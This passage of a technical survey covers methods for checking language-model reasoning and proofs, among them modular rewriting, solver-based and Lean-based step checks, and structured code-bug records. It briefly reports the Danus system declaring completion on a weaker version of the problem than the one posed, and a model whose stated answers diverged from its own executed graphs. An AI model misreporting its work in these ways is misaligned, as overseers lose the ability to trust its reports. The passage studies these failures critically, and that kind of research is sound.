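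A verifier given too little context can miss what a calculation means. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a runner in sixth place moves ahead two places, and the solution puts her eighth. The sum 6 + 2 = 8 is correct, so a verifier that saw only the sum would pass it. The verifier can catch the error only if it also reads that she moved ahead.

Checking steps one at a time can also miss gaps. If the school chain stopped at step 4 and gave 111 as the answer, every step would be valid, but the chain would never divide the items among the pupils. Fang and colleagues therefore end their worked examples with a separate check that the last result answers the question. A proof by cases needs a similar check, because every case given can be sound while another is missing.

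Later steps can provide evidence too, but using them has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues' method also checks whether a step supports the next one. With Qwen2.5-32B on medical chains, it located 40.0% of the errors, up from 27.6% for Graph of Verification, but passed only 71.1% of the sound chains, compared with 81.8% for Graph of Verification. Showing the verifier the end of the chain also brings back the risk that a plausible answer will influence its judgement of the steps.

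The long chains of reasoning models pose a further problem. *LCoT-GV* (2026) notes that Graph of Verification and similar methods mostly address ordinary chains. A long chain may need hundreds of checks. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, a sound chain would pass 200 independent checks only 13% of the time. Reasoning models also abandon false starts and correct their mistakes, so a program that stops at the first failure may reject a chain for a mistake that the model later fixed.

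In a long proof, the verifier may need more than a step's direct premises to check the step, because those premises can use notation or assumptions introduced pages earlier. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* examines which of this earlier notation and which assumptions the verifier should see with each step, in proofs rewritten as separate modules.

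## Does rewriting a proof as separate modules make errors easier to find?

Each lemma in a formal proof states exactly what it assumes and what it concludes, so a program can check it without rereading the rest of the proof. Proofs in ordinary language are rarely so explicit. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues have a language model rewrite a proof as separate modules, still in ordinary language, and then check each module in its own call. They call the format Pseudo-Formal and the checking procedure Block Verification.

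### Modules and the graphs that link them

A module is a triple (*P*, *c*, π), where *P* is a set of premises, *c* the conclusion, and π the proof of *c*. Two graphs link the modules. One, the dependency graph, shows which other modules' conclusions each proof uses. Barkallah and colleagues draw its arrows from a module to the ones it relies on, the reverse of the school chain's graph. The format forbids loops in the dependency graph because a loop would mean a circular argument.

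The other graph records inherited assumptions. After a section opens with "let *S* be a vector space", every lemma in it may use *S* without reintroducing it. A module can therefore use its own premises and those of every module above it in this graph. Each module has at most one parent, because two parents could pass down conflicting assumptions.

In the school problem, "a box holds 8 pens" would be an inherited assumption, while "81 pens remain" would be a conclusion that a later module uses. This distinction is more useful in longer arguments. For example, a proof by contradiction may assume for two pages that a number is rational, and a verifier that mistook this assumption for an established result might accept its use elsewhere.

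The verifier also has to check that a proof satisfies a module's premises before it uses the module's conclusion. For example, a lemma about positive numbers does not apply to a number that might be zero.

### From the original proof to a verdict

The method uses ordinary language models without further training:

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules. A separate check compares the rewrite with the original, and the model tries again if they differ.
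2. A verifier judges one module per call. It reads the module with its inherited premises, plus the premises and conclusions of the modules it uses, and assumes that those conclusions are correct.
3. Another model, the calibrator, compares the reported errors with the original proof and decides which ones count, according to how strict the user wants to be.
4. The system repeats the process *k* times and rejects the proof if any run finds an error.

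The last rule is the strict one from pessimistic verification, so a larger *k* means fewer missed errors but more false objections.

### What the context-length theorem proves

Suppose the text of each module is at most *L* characters long and no module has more than *D* others above it in the inheritance graph. Barkallah and colleagues prove that a Transformer of fixed size (the type of neural network behind current language models) can then check a proof of *n* modules in *n* calls, each with a context no longer than a constant times

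*L*(*L* + *D* + 1).

A module inherits from at most *D* others. It can use the conclusions of at most *L* others, because each citation takes at least one character. The verifier therefore reads material from at most *L* + *D* + 1 modules, including the module itself. This bound does not depend on *n*, but the length of the whole proof does.

The bound is loose. With *L* = 1,000 and *D* = 3, it is about a million characters, longer than most proofs. Measured lengths are more informative. In the competition test described below, the average module check used about 1,700 input tokens, including instructions, compared with 2,600 for a judge given the whole solution. Module checks did not get longer for longer solutions.

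The theorem assumes that the proof already consists of short modules. It does not show that every proof can take this form, or that a language model can rewrite one without changing it. Nor does it cover accuracy, because the Transformer reproduces the original verifier's mistakes. Barkallah and colleagues expect shorter contexts to improve accuracy because language models often perform worse as their input grows, but this is an empirical claim. The theorem covers only the second stage, and the calls that rewrite the proof, check the rewrite and calibrate the errors still take the whole proof as input.

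### A lemma used as if it said more

Barkallah and colleagues illustrate the method with a flawed solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns functions *f* from the rational numbers to the rational numbers (Chen, 2024, *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*). For any rational *a* and *b*, applying *f* to at least one of the numbers *a* + *f*(*b*) and *f*(*a*) + *b* must give the other.

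The task is to find the smallest *c* such that, for every such function, *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) takes at most *c* different values. The answer is 2. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6*, a computer-checked solution, derives a contradiction from the assumption that there are two distinct nonzero values, so the only possible values are zero and at most one other.

The flawed solution first proves that a set *S*, apparently the set of these values, cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero elements of *S* have the same sign. That does not follow, since {0, 1, −2} has no opposite pair but contains both a positive and a negative number. The rewritten proof puts the earlier result next to the lemma, so the verifier could compare the two statements directly, and it rejected the lemma.

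If *S* is the set of values, it has at most one nonzero element, so the stronger claim happens to be true. A verifier that had the answer to the problem might therefore accept the claim, even though the proof doesn't support it. The example shows what a faithful judgement requires, but Barkallah and colleagues chose it because the method succeeded, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

### Competition solutions, papers and refereed proofs

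The first test used the 200 model-written solutions in Hard2Verify. GPT-5.4 mini performed every stage of the modular method, and the baseline was the same model judging the whole solution. With eight runs each, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per solution. It also found every wrong step in a flawed solution more often.

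When used to accept or reject whole solutions, the modular method caught many more of the flawed ones, but its rejections were not consistently more precise. A single false flag is enough to reject a sound solution, so reducing the total number of false flags doesn't guarantee fewer false rejections.

For the second test, Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench from 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. The verifier read the uncorrected version and listed where it found mistakes. After eight runs, the modular method had found more of the 109 known errors than the baseline, but both methods still missed roughly 40%. Both also reported several places per paper that matched no known error, though some of these may be real errors that the authors hadn't disclosed.

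A reported error counted as correct if it was in the right theorem or lemma, even if the verifier's objection was wrong. A verifier could therefore get credit for inventing a mistake in a lemma that was wrong for another reason. In a smaller test on 35 of the papers, the modular method beat the baseline with the nano, mini and full-size versions of GPT-5.4, so its advantage remained with a stronger model.

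FirstProofGradingBench, the third test, requires a verifier to identify both where an error is and why it is an error. Its proofs come from *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Mathematicians refereed the proofs blind, on a scale from essentially flawless to rejected (Harvard CMSA, *First Proof, Second Batch*, 2026). Barkallah and colleagues left out one system whose proofs contained many errors. From the rest, they kept only proofs that every referee thought needed major revisions or that every referee called essentially flawless. That left 13 flawed and 3 sound proofs, with 24 errors in total.

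With GPT-5.5 and a single run, the modular method found about 16 of the 24 errors (a recall of 0.66), and the baseline found about 13 (0.54). Their precision was nearly the same, at 0.77 for the modular method and 0.76 for the baseline. Further runs raised the modular method's recall to 0.71 but hardly changed the baseline's.

One run of the modular method cost about nine times as much as one whole-proof judgement on Hard2Verify and about ten times as much on the papers. On the refereed proofs, at least, spending the extra money on more runs of the baseline would not have closed the gap.

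A difference of three errors is still weak evidence, and GPT-5.5 decided which objections matched the referees'. Barkallah and colleagues reviewed eight of the matches it credited to the modular method and disagreed with two. Three sound proofs are also too few to estimate how often either method rejects good work. As provers improve, errors in newer proofs may be rarer and harder to find. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the best system passed nine of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch in October 2026.

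### Does the gain come from rewriting or from separate checks?

Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and repeated the Hard2Verify test.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | better than the baseline |
| No check on the rewrite | slightly below the full method, still above the baseline |
| Rewritten proof judged in one call | below the full method, still above the baseline |
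| Modules checked separately, every reported error accepted | below the baseline |
| No rewrite, each step judged with the whole solution in view | more precise, but with much lower recall for the same number of runs |
| No rewrite, each step judged with only the problem in view | worse than the version above on both measures |

Rewriting a solution as separate modules made errors easier to find even when a single call judged the whole rewrite, and checking each module separately helped further. Checking the original steps separately, without rewriting them, did not help. When each check included the whole solution, this approach needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the recall that the baseline achieved in one call.

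The calibrator made a large difference. Without its judgement, the module checks did worse than asking a model to read the whole solution. On Hard2Verify, the calibrator filters the reported errors, but it also reads the original solution, grades every step again and can report errors that the module checks missed. The final verdict is therefore partly a judgement of the whole solution, informed by the rewrite and the module reports.

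This makes it unclear how much of the gain comes from the modules and how much from the calibrator's second check of the reported errors. Giving the same calibrator the errors reported by the whole-chain judge could help answer this. The tests also don't include a version that judges each original step with only its premises, as PARC does. That version would separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of choosing the right context.

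The refereed proofs are better evidence for the module checks because the calibrator could not add errors there, and it could dismiss an objection only for overlooking something in the original proof, not for being mathematically wrong. The modular method still found more errors than the baseline, but the test was much smaller and used a stronger model.

### When the rewrite changes the proof

Suppose a model rewrites the faulty school chain, silently corrects 12 × 8 = 98 to 12 × 8 = 96, and adjusts the later numbers. Every module would be correct, and the verifier would accept the rewrite even though the original proof was wrong. The model could also introduce an error, for instance by dropping the assumption that *x* is not zero. The verifier would then reject a division by *x* that was valid in the original.

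The calibrator can catch an error introduced by the rewrite by comparing the verifier's objection with the original proof. It is harder to catch a rewrite that silently fixes a mistake in the original, because the verifier then has no mistake to object to. On Hard2Verify and the papers, the calibrator might still detect the original mistake, since it can report errors that the verifier did not raise. It could not do this on the refereed proofs, so the only safeguard there was the check on the rewrite.

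The prompts tell the model not to strengthen or fix the argument as it rewrites it. The prompt for the refereed proofs adds that where the original asserts a step without proof, the module must do the same or give "None" as its proof. For those proofs, one check compares each module with the original, and another looks for anything missing from the rewrite as a whole. On Hard2Verify, however, the model gets three attempts at the rewrite, and the system then verifies the last one even if it still fails the check.

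Barkallah and colleagues do not report how often rewriting removed or created an error. On Hard2Verify, removing the check on rewrites made little difference, which could mean most rewrites were accurate or the check missed most of the changes. They list 1,600 rewriting calls for 1,600 runs, so either the check never sent a rewrite back or the count leaves out repeated attempts. A direct test would be to plant known errors in proofs and count how many survive the rewriting.

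Rewriting the proofs and checking the rewrites accounted for about half the cost on Hard2Verify. A model could avoid both steps by writing its proof as modules from the start, and Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to do so.

### Writing proofs as modules from the start

*Danus* (Liu, Gao et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents for research mathematics that already works in a similar way. Several worker agents propose claims, each with a proof and a list of the verified facts it uses. A fresh copy of the verifier judges each claim, given only the claim, its proof and the cited facts. If the claim passes, the system adds it to a shared dependency graph as a new fact.

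If a fact turns out to be wrong, Danus removes it and everything that depends on it. PARC traces the same kind of dependencies but has to infer them afterwards, whereas Danus records them as it builds the proof.

The problem in the largest of the six case studies was to extend a geometric construction to matroids, abstract structures that generalise linear independence. Seven workers produced 3,157 verified facts over about five days. The final theorem depends on 664 of them, in chains up to 54 facts deep.

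A proof of this size needs a very reliable verifier. If each of the 664 facts had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, there would be only a 51% chance that all of them were right. To raise that to 95%, the error rate could be no higher than about 1 in 13,000. Liu and colleagues call the verifier's precision the "load-bearing assumption" of the design.

The case studies report only a handful of verifier errors, most of them due to mistakes in the cited literature. In one case, the researchers had to remove 23 facts because a reference contained an incorrect definition. But they did not test the verifier with planted errors, and the human experts checked the finished papers, not every fact in the graph, so the true error rate could be higher than these few errors suggest.

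The experts found two problems in the matroid paper. One lemma lacked a valid justification, although the verifier had checked the manuscript section by section. The lemma is true and has a short proof. The system had also reported completion after solving the problem for rational coefficients, when the question asked for integer ones. Checking claims one at a time can't detect this kind of mistake. For the refereed proofs, Barkallah and colleagues guard against it with a separate check that the theorem matches the problem.

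Rethlas, Danus's predecessor, used the same worker and verifier models but failed three times on the matroid problem. It keeps the whole argument in one document and follows one line of reasoning at a time. Liu and colleagues credit the different result to how Danus organises the work. However, Danus also had seven workers, a planning agent and occasional advice from GPT-5.5-pro, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modular proofs.

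Danus still has to translate the verified facts into a readable paper. This step often introduces errors where the text compresses several facts into one or joins facts that don't quite fit together, so Danus sends the finished manuscript back to the verifier. In one case, the draft misstated a key lemma even though the facts behind it were sound, and the verifier rejected the draft until Danus corrected it.

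### A structured record for software bugs

Structured reasoning can also help outside mathematics. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, which audits how language models explain security flaws in code. One such flaw is use-after-free, in which a program tries to use memory it has already released.

In one example, a code comment wrongly describes `cache_remove` as removing an entry, when the function only takes the entry out of an index. The real bug is in later lines, which release the entry and then read its name. A model correctly reported a use-after-free flaw but attributed it to `cache_remove`, and a second model that checked the explanation missed the mistake.

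VERA instead requires the model to fill in a record with four parts: the variables and operations involved, the changes of state along each path through the code, the flaws found, and the verdict. The false claim that cache_remove released the memory then appears as a specific entry, which a program can compare with the code. Most of VERA's eight checks use fixed rules. It uses language models mainly to look for unsupported assumptions and to check whether the record correctly tracks different names for the same memory.

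Hu and colleagues planted errors in these records and compared VERA with language models judging the same records. The table gives the range of detection rates across five types of flaw, for the checks that rely mainly on rules.

| Planted error | VERA | GPT-4.1 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong list of variables or operations | 53–68% | 53–75% | 98–100% |
| Path that the record never declares | 100% | 68–75% | 99–100% |
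| Reliance on code that never runs | 44–91% | 20–35% | 100% |
| Missing or extra step in the trace | 59–71% | 10–44% | 94–100% |
| Wrong change of state | 100% | 0–50% | 100% |
| Verdict that contradicts the record | 100% | 86–100% | 89–100% |

VERA's perfect scores are not surprising, since some of the planted errors, such as undeclared paths, are what its rules check for. Fixed rules are not always better than a language model at checking a structured record. Mistral did better than VERA at finding wrong lists and trace errors, with false alarms in at most 2% of cases, though its false alarms reached 26% for undeclared paths. The choice of model mattered even more for unsupported assumptions, which VERA uses a language model to find. VERA caught 20% to 47% of them with GPT-4.1 and 90% to 100% with Mistral.

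The paper also reports that a judge reading free-form explanations missed 87% of the reasoning errors that VERA exposed. This figure relies on VERA's own reports, not human labels, as the ground truth. The free-form explanations were also separate from the structured records in which VERA found the errors, and may not have contained the same errors. The figure therefore doesn't show how much the structure itself helps.

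VERA's error rates were almost the same for records with right and wrong verdicts, differing by at most 5 percentage points on each of the six checks in the table. Hu and colleagues conclude that models often reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. But many of the reported errors may instead be mistakes in filling in the record that had little to do with how the model reached its verdict. Human review of a sample of the reported errors would help distinguish these explanations.

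The format can also make a model look better than it is, because VERA checks only what the record contains and has fewer chances to find a mistake when the model records fewer claims. Hu and colleagues saw this with smaller open models. Comparing the list of operations with the source code reveals some omissions, but not those that depend on code the model was never shown.

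## Can a logic solver or proof checker judge the steps?

Pseudo-Formalization rewrites a proof as separate modules but keeps it in ordinary language, so a language model still has to judge each module. A logic solver or proof checker can judge a step mechanically once someone has translated it into formulas. To test whether premises entail a conclusion, a solver such as Z3 checks whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the conclusion follows. A proof checker such as Lean instead needs a finished proof.

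Logic solvers and proof checkers guarantee that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises, and fluent wording cannot affect the result. The premises may still be false, and the formulas may not match the meaning of the steps in the chain.

### Translating a chain into logic

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, present a system that keeps a growing set of formulas and compares each new step with it. A language model does the translating, and Z3 does the logic. For each step, VeriCoT works as follows:

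1. The model translates the step into first-order logic, reusing names from earlier steps where it can and adding new ones where it must. If repeated attempts fail, the step is "untranslatable".
2. If the earlier formulas entail the opposite of the new one, the step is a "contradiction".
3. If the earlier formulas entail the new one, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, the model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common knowledge, and Z3 discards any that conflict with the earlier formulas. The step passes if the remaining premises close the gap. If they don't, it is "ungrounded".
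5. Optionally, a second call to a language model judges whether the source supports each premise, or whether a premise from common knowledge is acceptable.

The chain passes only if every step passes. In the paper's example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

| Step in the chain | Formula | Premise added |
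|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | the same statement, from the question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birthYear(*x*), from common knowledge |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | ∀*x*: (age(*x*, 2023) ≤ 18 and *x* lives with a parent) → Qualifies(*x*) | the same rule with age below 21, from the document |
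| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | Qualifies(charlie) | none |

The third step follows from the document's rule because it is a narrower version of that rule. The fourth step follows from the second and third, and the fact that Charlie lives with Bob.

Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the second step said "at most 15". The formulas above don't support this. A child of 14 satisfies both limits, so the step would be ungrounded instead. To get a contradiction, VeriCoT would also need a premise that Charlie is at least 17. The chain fails either way, but someone repairing it would get a different diagnosis.

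The last formula also leaves out the year. If a later step in the chain stated that Charlie qualifies in 2030, when he will be at least 24, and the model again wrote Qualifies(charlie), Z3 would accept it. The deduction would be valid, but the formula would no longer match the step.

### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), tax law (SARA) and biomedical questions (BioASQ). They define precision as the share of passed chains with the right final answer. The last column, for failed chains, is calculated from their other figures.

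| Dataset | Chains passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

A pass from VeriCoT is useful evidence that an answer is correct on the logic puzzles, but weak evidence on biomedical questions. Precision based on final answers is also a poor test of faithful judgement. Most failures were ungrounded steps, and the figures don't separate unsound steps from sound ones that VeriCoT failed to support.

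Without the search for premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA, because ordinary chains omit so many premises. But the search also makes the verdict depend on a language model's judgement again. The model looks for premises that would make a given step follow, so it may invent them. The judge accepted 87% to 96% of the premises from the source text and 84% to 93% of those from common knowledge. If a chain needed four common-knowledge premises, each with an independent 84% chance of being acceptable, all four would be acceptable only about half the time.

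Using VeriCoT's error reports to revise failed chains raised verification pass rates by 8 to 15 points, but changed the accuracy of the final answers by about 2 points at most, sometimes for the worse.

VeriCoT's verdicts were more useful for choosing training data. Feng and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on chains written by Claude. Training on chains that passed VeriCoT's check raised accuracy on ProofWriter from 47.5% to 51.1%, while training on randomly chosen chains gave 47.3%. On BioASQ, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 79.7%, compared with 78.5% for random chains. Further training on pairs of passed and failed chains raised the pass rate by about 4 points on each dataset but barely changed accuracy. Feng and colleagues attribute the benefit of filtering to the larger share of right answers among passed chains, so the accuracy gains don't show that the model learned sounder reasoning.

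### Comparing solvers with language models on labelled steps

A proper test of a step verifier requires labels for the steps. Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, labelled 5,194 steps in 1,409 chains by hand. A step is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, grounded if every premise comes from the context or an earlier conclusion, and sound if it is both.

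One of their examples shows why steps need separate labels for validity and grounding. Every game in the Top List either won critical acclaim or sold a million copies. "Legend of Zelda" is in the list and did not win acclaim, so the correct conclusion is that it sold a million copies. A faulty chain first concludes that the game did win acclaim, which is invalid. The next step reaches the right answer by using an ungrounded rule that acclaimed games sell a million copies. That step is valid given the rule, so a solver that checked only the inference would pass it.

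Sadeddine and Suchanek made some of the chains by negating, replacing or removing a statement in a published proof. Language models from 2023 and 2024 wrote the others. The annotators agreed on 98.6% of the labels. REVEAL's annotators disagreed much more about its steps. The two studies measure agreement differently, but self-contained deductions are probably easier to label than everyday reasoning.

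Language models recognised unsound steps fairly well, and existing symbolic methods did worse. Differences in phrasing cause much of the symbolic methods' error. If a program represents "is selected in the Top List" and "is in the Top List" by two unrelated symbols, it can't connect them, so it rejects sound steps.

Sadeddine and Suchanek's system, VANESSA, uses fixed grammatical patterns to find words such as "if", "and" and "everyone", and keeps each simple sentence whole. A language model decides only whether one short sentence implies another, for example whether "Alex plays football" implies "Alex does sports", and a program handles the rest of the deduction. The version without a language model rarely accepted an invalid step but rejected many valid ones. The version with one did about as well as methods that rely entirely on a language model, though no method solved the task perfectly.

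VANESSA also restricts the rules of classical logic, in which contradictory premises entail every statement. A solver given contradictory formulas would therefore pass any step. VeriCoT reduces this risk by checking new premises for conflicts with earlier formulas.

*Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment*, a follow-up by Sadeddine and Suchanek (2026), objects to systems in which a language model does the whole translation into formal logic. It argues that if we don't trust the model to reason formally, we have no reason to trust its translation. This goes too far, since translating one sentence can be much easier than following a long argument. But a bad translation is especially harmful when a solver's proof makes the result look certain.

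The follow-up adapts VANESSA to answer yes-or-no questions, and its results show the drawback of avoiding language models altogether. The purely symbolic version had a precision of 98% and a recall of 83% on ProofWriter, where the wording is regular. On FOLIO, where the sentences are more varied, its precision was 100% but its recall was only 3%.

### Proving each step in Lean

Z3 works well for rules and simple arithmetic, but mathematical chains often need a richer language. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks the steps of such chains in Lean. For each step, GPT-4o writes a theorem that would justify it, with the earlier results as premises and the new result as the conclusion. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem, and Lean checks the attempts. Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, the translation failed, Lean accepted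 a proof, or no proof was found.

In one of their examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the chain concludes that the original price was $36. The theorem assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price, and Lean accepts the proof. Suppose the chain had instead calculated the sale price as 60% of the original price and concluded that the original price was $24. If GPT-4o made the same mistake when writing the theorem, it would write 0.6 instead of 0.4, and Lean would accept that proof too.

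Failing to find a proof is also weak evidence of an error. In the faulty school chain, 12 × 8 = 98 has no proof, but the prover would also fail to find a proof for a true statement that is too hard for it. Step 3 passes because 98 − 15 is 83.

Liu and colleagues translated 30,809 of 43,652 steps, or 71%, into valid Lean, and the prover proved 81% of those. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from chains with the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps without a proof. This gap is modest for such a strict check, though a sound step can easily belong to a chain that goes wrong elsewhere. The translations are a clearer weakness, because GPT-4o-mini rated 18.6% of them as poor matches for the original step, and a proof of a poor match is not reliable evidence about the chain.

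Because single states are noisy, Safe doesn't reject a chain when one step fails. Instead, a small neural network uses the sequence of states to estimate whether the final answer is right, and Safe combines this estimate with an ordinary PRM's score. The next table shows each method's accuracy on 500 MATH problems when it chose among five solutions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Math 7B | GPT-4o |
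|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 39.3% | 78.9% |
| Best single PRM | 58.1% | 49.7% | 79.8% |
| Lean states only | 55.1% | 48.2% | 78.9% |
| Best pair of reward models without Lean | 59.6% | 50.1% | 79.8% |
| Lean states with a PRM (Safe) | 60.0% | 52.4% | 80.4% |
| At least one of the five is right | 70.8% | 62.6% | 87.8% |

Safe did best with all three models, but combining any two scores tends to help. Lean added 2.3 points over the best pair of reward models for DeepSeek-Math. For the other two models it added 0.4 to 0.6 points, which is two or three problems out of 500. Safe needs roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM.

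The final score comes from the small network, so it isn't a proof either. The network's input excludes the text, so style can't affect the score directly, but it includes the number of steps, and the network could learn that long chains are more often wrong. Stronger provers would leave fewer true statements unproved, but they would not correct a theorem that misstates the step.

### Reasoning that a program runs

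Reasoning doesn't need to be translated afterwards if the model writes it in a form that a program can run. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues train models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to write a graph of constants and operations instead of prose. A program runs the graph, and the graph's last value is the answer. In the school problem, the model would write a node that multiplies 12 by 8, and the program would calculate 96, so the model couldn't write 98 by mistake. But if the model wrote a node that multiplied 12 by 9, the program would run the graph without detecting the error.

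The models learn first from example graphs, then from rewards for a valid format, a correct result and steps that match a reference graph. The table gives average accuracy over four models. For the two proof datasets, Entailment and ProofWriter, a proof counted as correct only if all of it matched the reference.

| Dataset | Trained on written chains | Trained by reward on free-form reasoning | Trained by reward on graphs |
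|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with redefined operators | 24% | 8% | 35% |
| iGSM (generated word problems) | 49% | 32% | 59% |
| MATH | 40% | 61% | 19% |
| Entailment | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| ProofWriter | 48% | 10% | 61% |

Graphs did best on four of the five datasets but far worse on MATH. Senatorov and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised solutions to MATH problems, which would help free-form reasoning more than graphs. Competition mathematics may also be hard to express as a short list of arithmetic operations. On the modified GSM8K, 72% to 87% of the failures came from wrong operations or formulas, which running the graph can't detect.

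A separate experiment tested whether the chain was faithful, meaning that the stated answer came from the graph. The models wrote a graph and then stated an answer themselves. The modified GSM8K gives +, −, × and / a new meaning in each problem. When a program ran the 4B Qwen model's graphs, 44.3% gave the right result, but only 0.2% of the model's stated answers were right. Of those stated answers, 42.0% matched the answers to the original problems.

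Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model was recalling memorised answers. But running the same graph with ordinary arithmetic also gives the original answer, so the model may have used its graph without applying the operators' new meanings. The similar figures of 44.3% and 42.0% fit this explanation well. Changing the numbers in the problems would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a system should take its answer from the program that runs the graph, because the answer the model states can differ from the program's.

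### Proofs that two programs behave the same

A more demanding approach lets the model choose its own argument but requires it to state every claim precisely. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five recent models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages. The models had to prove that both programs in a pair always behave the same. A proof consists of claims about pairs of program fragments, written

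*C* ~ *D* : Φ ⇒ Φ′.

This claim means that if the variables of the two programs satisfy Φ before fragments *C* and *D* run, then either both fragments run forever or both finish with variables that satisfy Φ′. Two successive claims can be joined only if the Φ′ of the first implies the Φ of the second. A checker uses the solver cvc5 to test both the claims and these links. A model may leave a claim unproved, in which case cvc5 tests it directly.

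One pair of programs draws a fractal image pixel by pixel. The original resets the variables *x* and *y* after each pixel, and the optimised version resets them before the next one. In a free-text explanation, Claude Opus 5.5 rightly called the programs equivalent but wrongly claimed that *x* and *y* match at the start of every pass through the outer loop. In a sample run, the second pass began with *x* = 0 in one program and *x* = 5 in the other. To write a formal proof, Opus had to state what was actually true at that point, and it gave a correct condition with separate cases for before, between and after the pixels.

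The table gives results over all 200 pairs. "Left to the solver" is the share of program statements covered by unproved claims in the accepted first proofs.

| Model | Right verdict in free text | First proof accepted | Accepted after feedback | Left to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | over 97% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% | 77% |
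| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | about 50% | 94% |

The free-text verdicts are a weak test because every pair was equivalent, so a model that always output "equivalent" would score 100%. Some first proofs were also rejected for reasons unrelated to logic, including 58 of Opus's that the checker couldn't read. An accepted proof may contain little reasoning by the model, since 38 of Luna's 81 accepted first proofs left every statement to the solver.

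The models also judged individual claims and links from their own proofs, and agreed with cvc5 98.8% of the time. Most of the claims were true, so this rate can hide errors on the false ones. Of the 411 that cvc5 refuted, the models accepted 27, a false acceptance rate of 6.6%. Checking claims one at a time can also miss faulty links between them. cvc5 refuted a link in 32 of the 542 first proofs whose unproved claims were all valid. Safe has no comparable check that the theorems for successive steps fit together.

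Even when cvc5 approves a pair, it could have missed a difference that appears only in longer runs or with larger numbers, because it follows each loop for only a limited number of rounds and represents numbers with a fixed number of bits. The study included no pairs that behave differently, so it doesn't show how often the whole procedure would accept a false claim of equivalence.

### A sound checker with the wrong question

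*Grading the Graders* examines how a correct checker can still give a misleading verdict. It tests a system in which a language model splits a mathematics problem into parts and solves them, a program checks the parts, and the model combines the results. The checker passed all 42 of its own tests. On 20 problems, however, the whole system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the language model alone got all 20 right every time. The score depended largely on how the model split the problems, and the checker could only check the parts it received. The tests are small and use one model family.

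| Weakness | Example | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker receives the wrong subproblem | 12 boxes of 9 pens instead of 8 | compare the formal statement with the original text, and check the final answer against the whole problem | the comparison may repeat the misreading |
| Some cases are missing | solving *x*² = 2*x* and finding only *x* = 2 | compute all solutions, or prove that the cases cover every possibility | many questions have no complete list of cases |
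| The tested model sets the conditions | a chain assumes the total of 111 that it should derive | fix the goal and the allowed premises beforehand, from an independent source | the independent source may be wrong |

Checking the final answer also protects against errors made when combining the parts. In one trial, the system reported the range as −1 to 1 when it was 0 to 1. Such an error can occur even when every part is correct, so only a check of the final result could catch it.

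A check can confirm that an answer is correct without showing that it is complete. Substituting *x* = 2 into *x*² = 2*x* confirms that 2 is a solution, but it can't reveal that 0 is another. The author's system proposed only 2 when the answers were 0 and 2, and substitution passed it. A program that found all the solutions and compared them with the proposed answer would have caught the omission. For a proof by cases, a solver can check completeness by proving that at least one of the cases always holds.

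These guarantees apply only where a program can find every solution, as it can for polynomial equations of low degree. In medical diagnosis, no program can list every possible explanation of a patient's symptoms, so a verifier can only compare the proposed diagnosis with the evidence. *Grading the Graders* recommends stating the limits of the guarantees in advance and testing problems just outside them.

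The equivalence study has a strong safeguard against a model setting its own conditions, because the researchers fix the starting conditions and the goal. The checker rejects any proof that ends in a different claim, as 46 of the 1,000 first proofs did. VeriCoT is more vulnerable to this problem because a language model both proposes the missing premises and judges them. Using a second language model as the judge helps only partly, since the two may share misconceptions. A person could review the premises instead, and if there are few of them, this is easier than reviewing the whole chain.

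## Can bad reasoning be recognised from its graph or from the model's activations?

Solvers and proof checkers need a formal translation of each step. Some researchers avoid translation by looking for signs of an error in the model's activations or in the graph of links between the written steps. Methods that use these signs may predict errors well without testing whether a step follows from its premises.

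### Activations and attribution graphs

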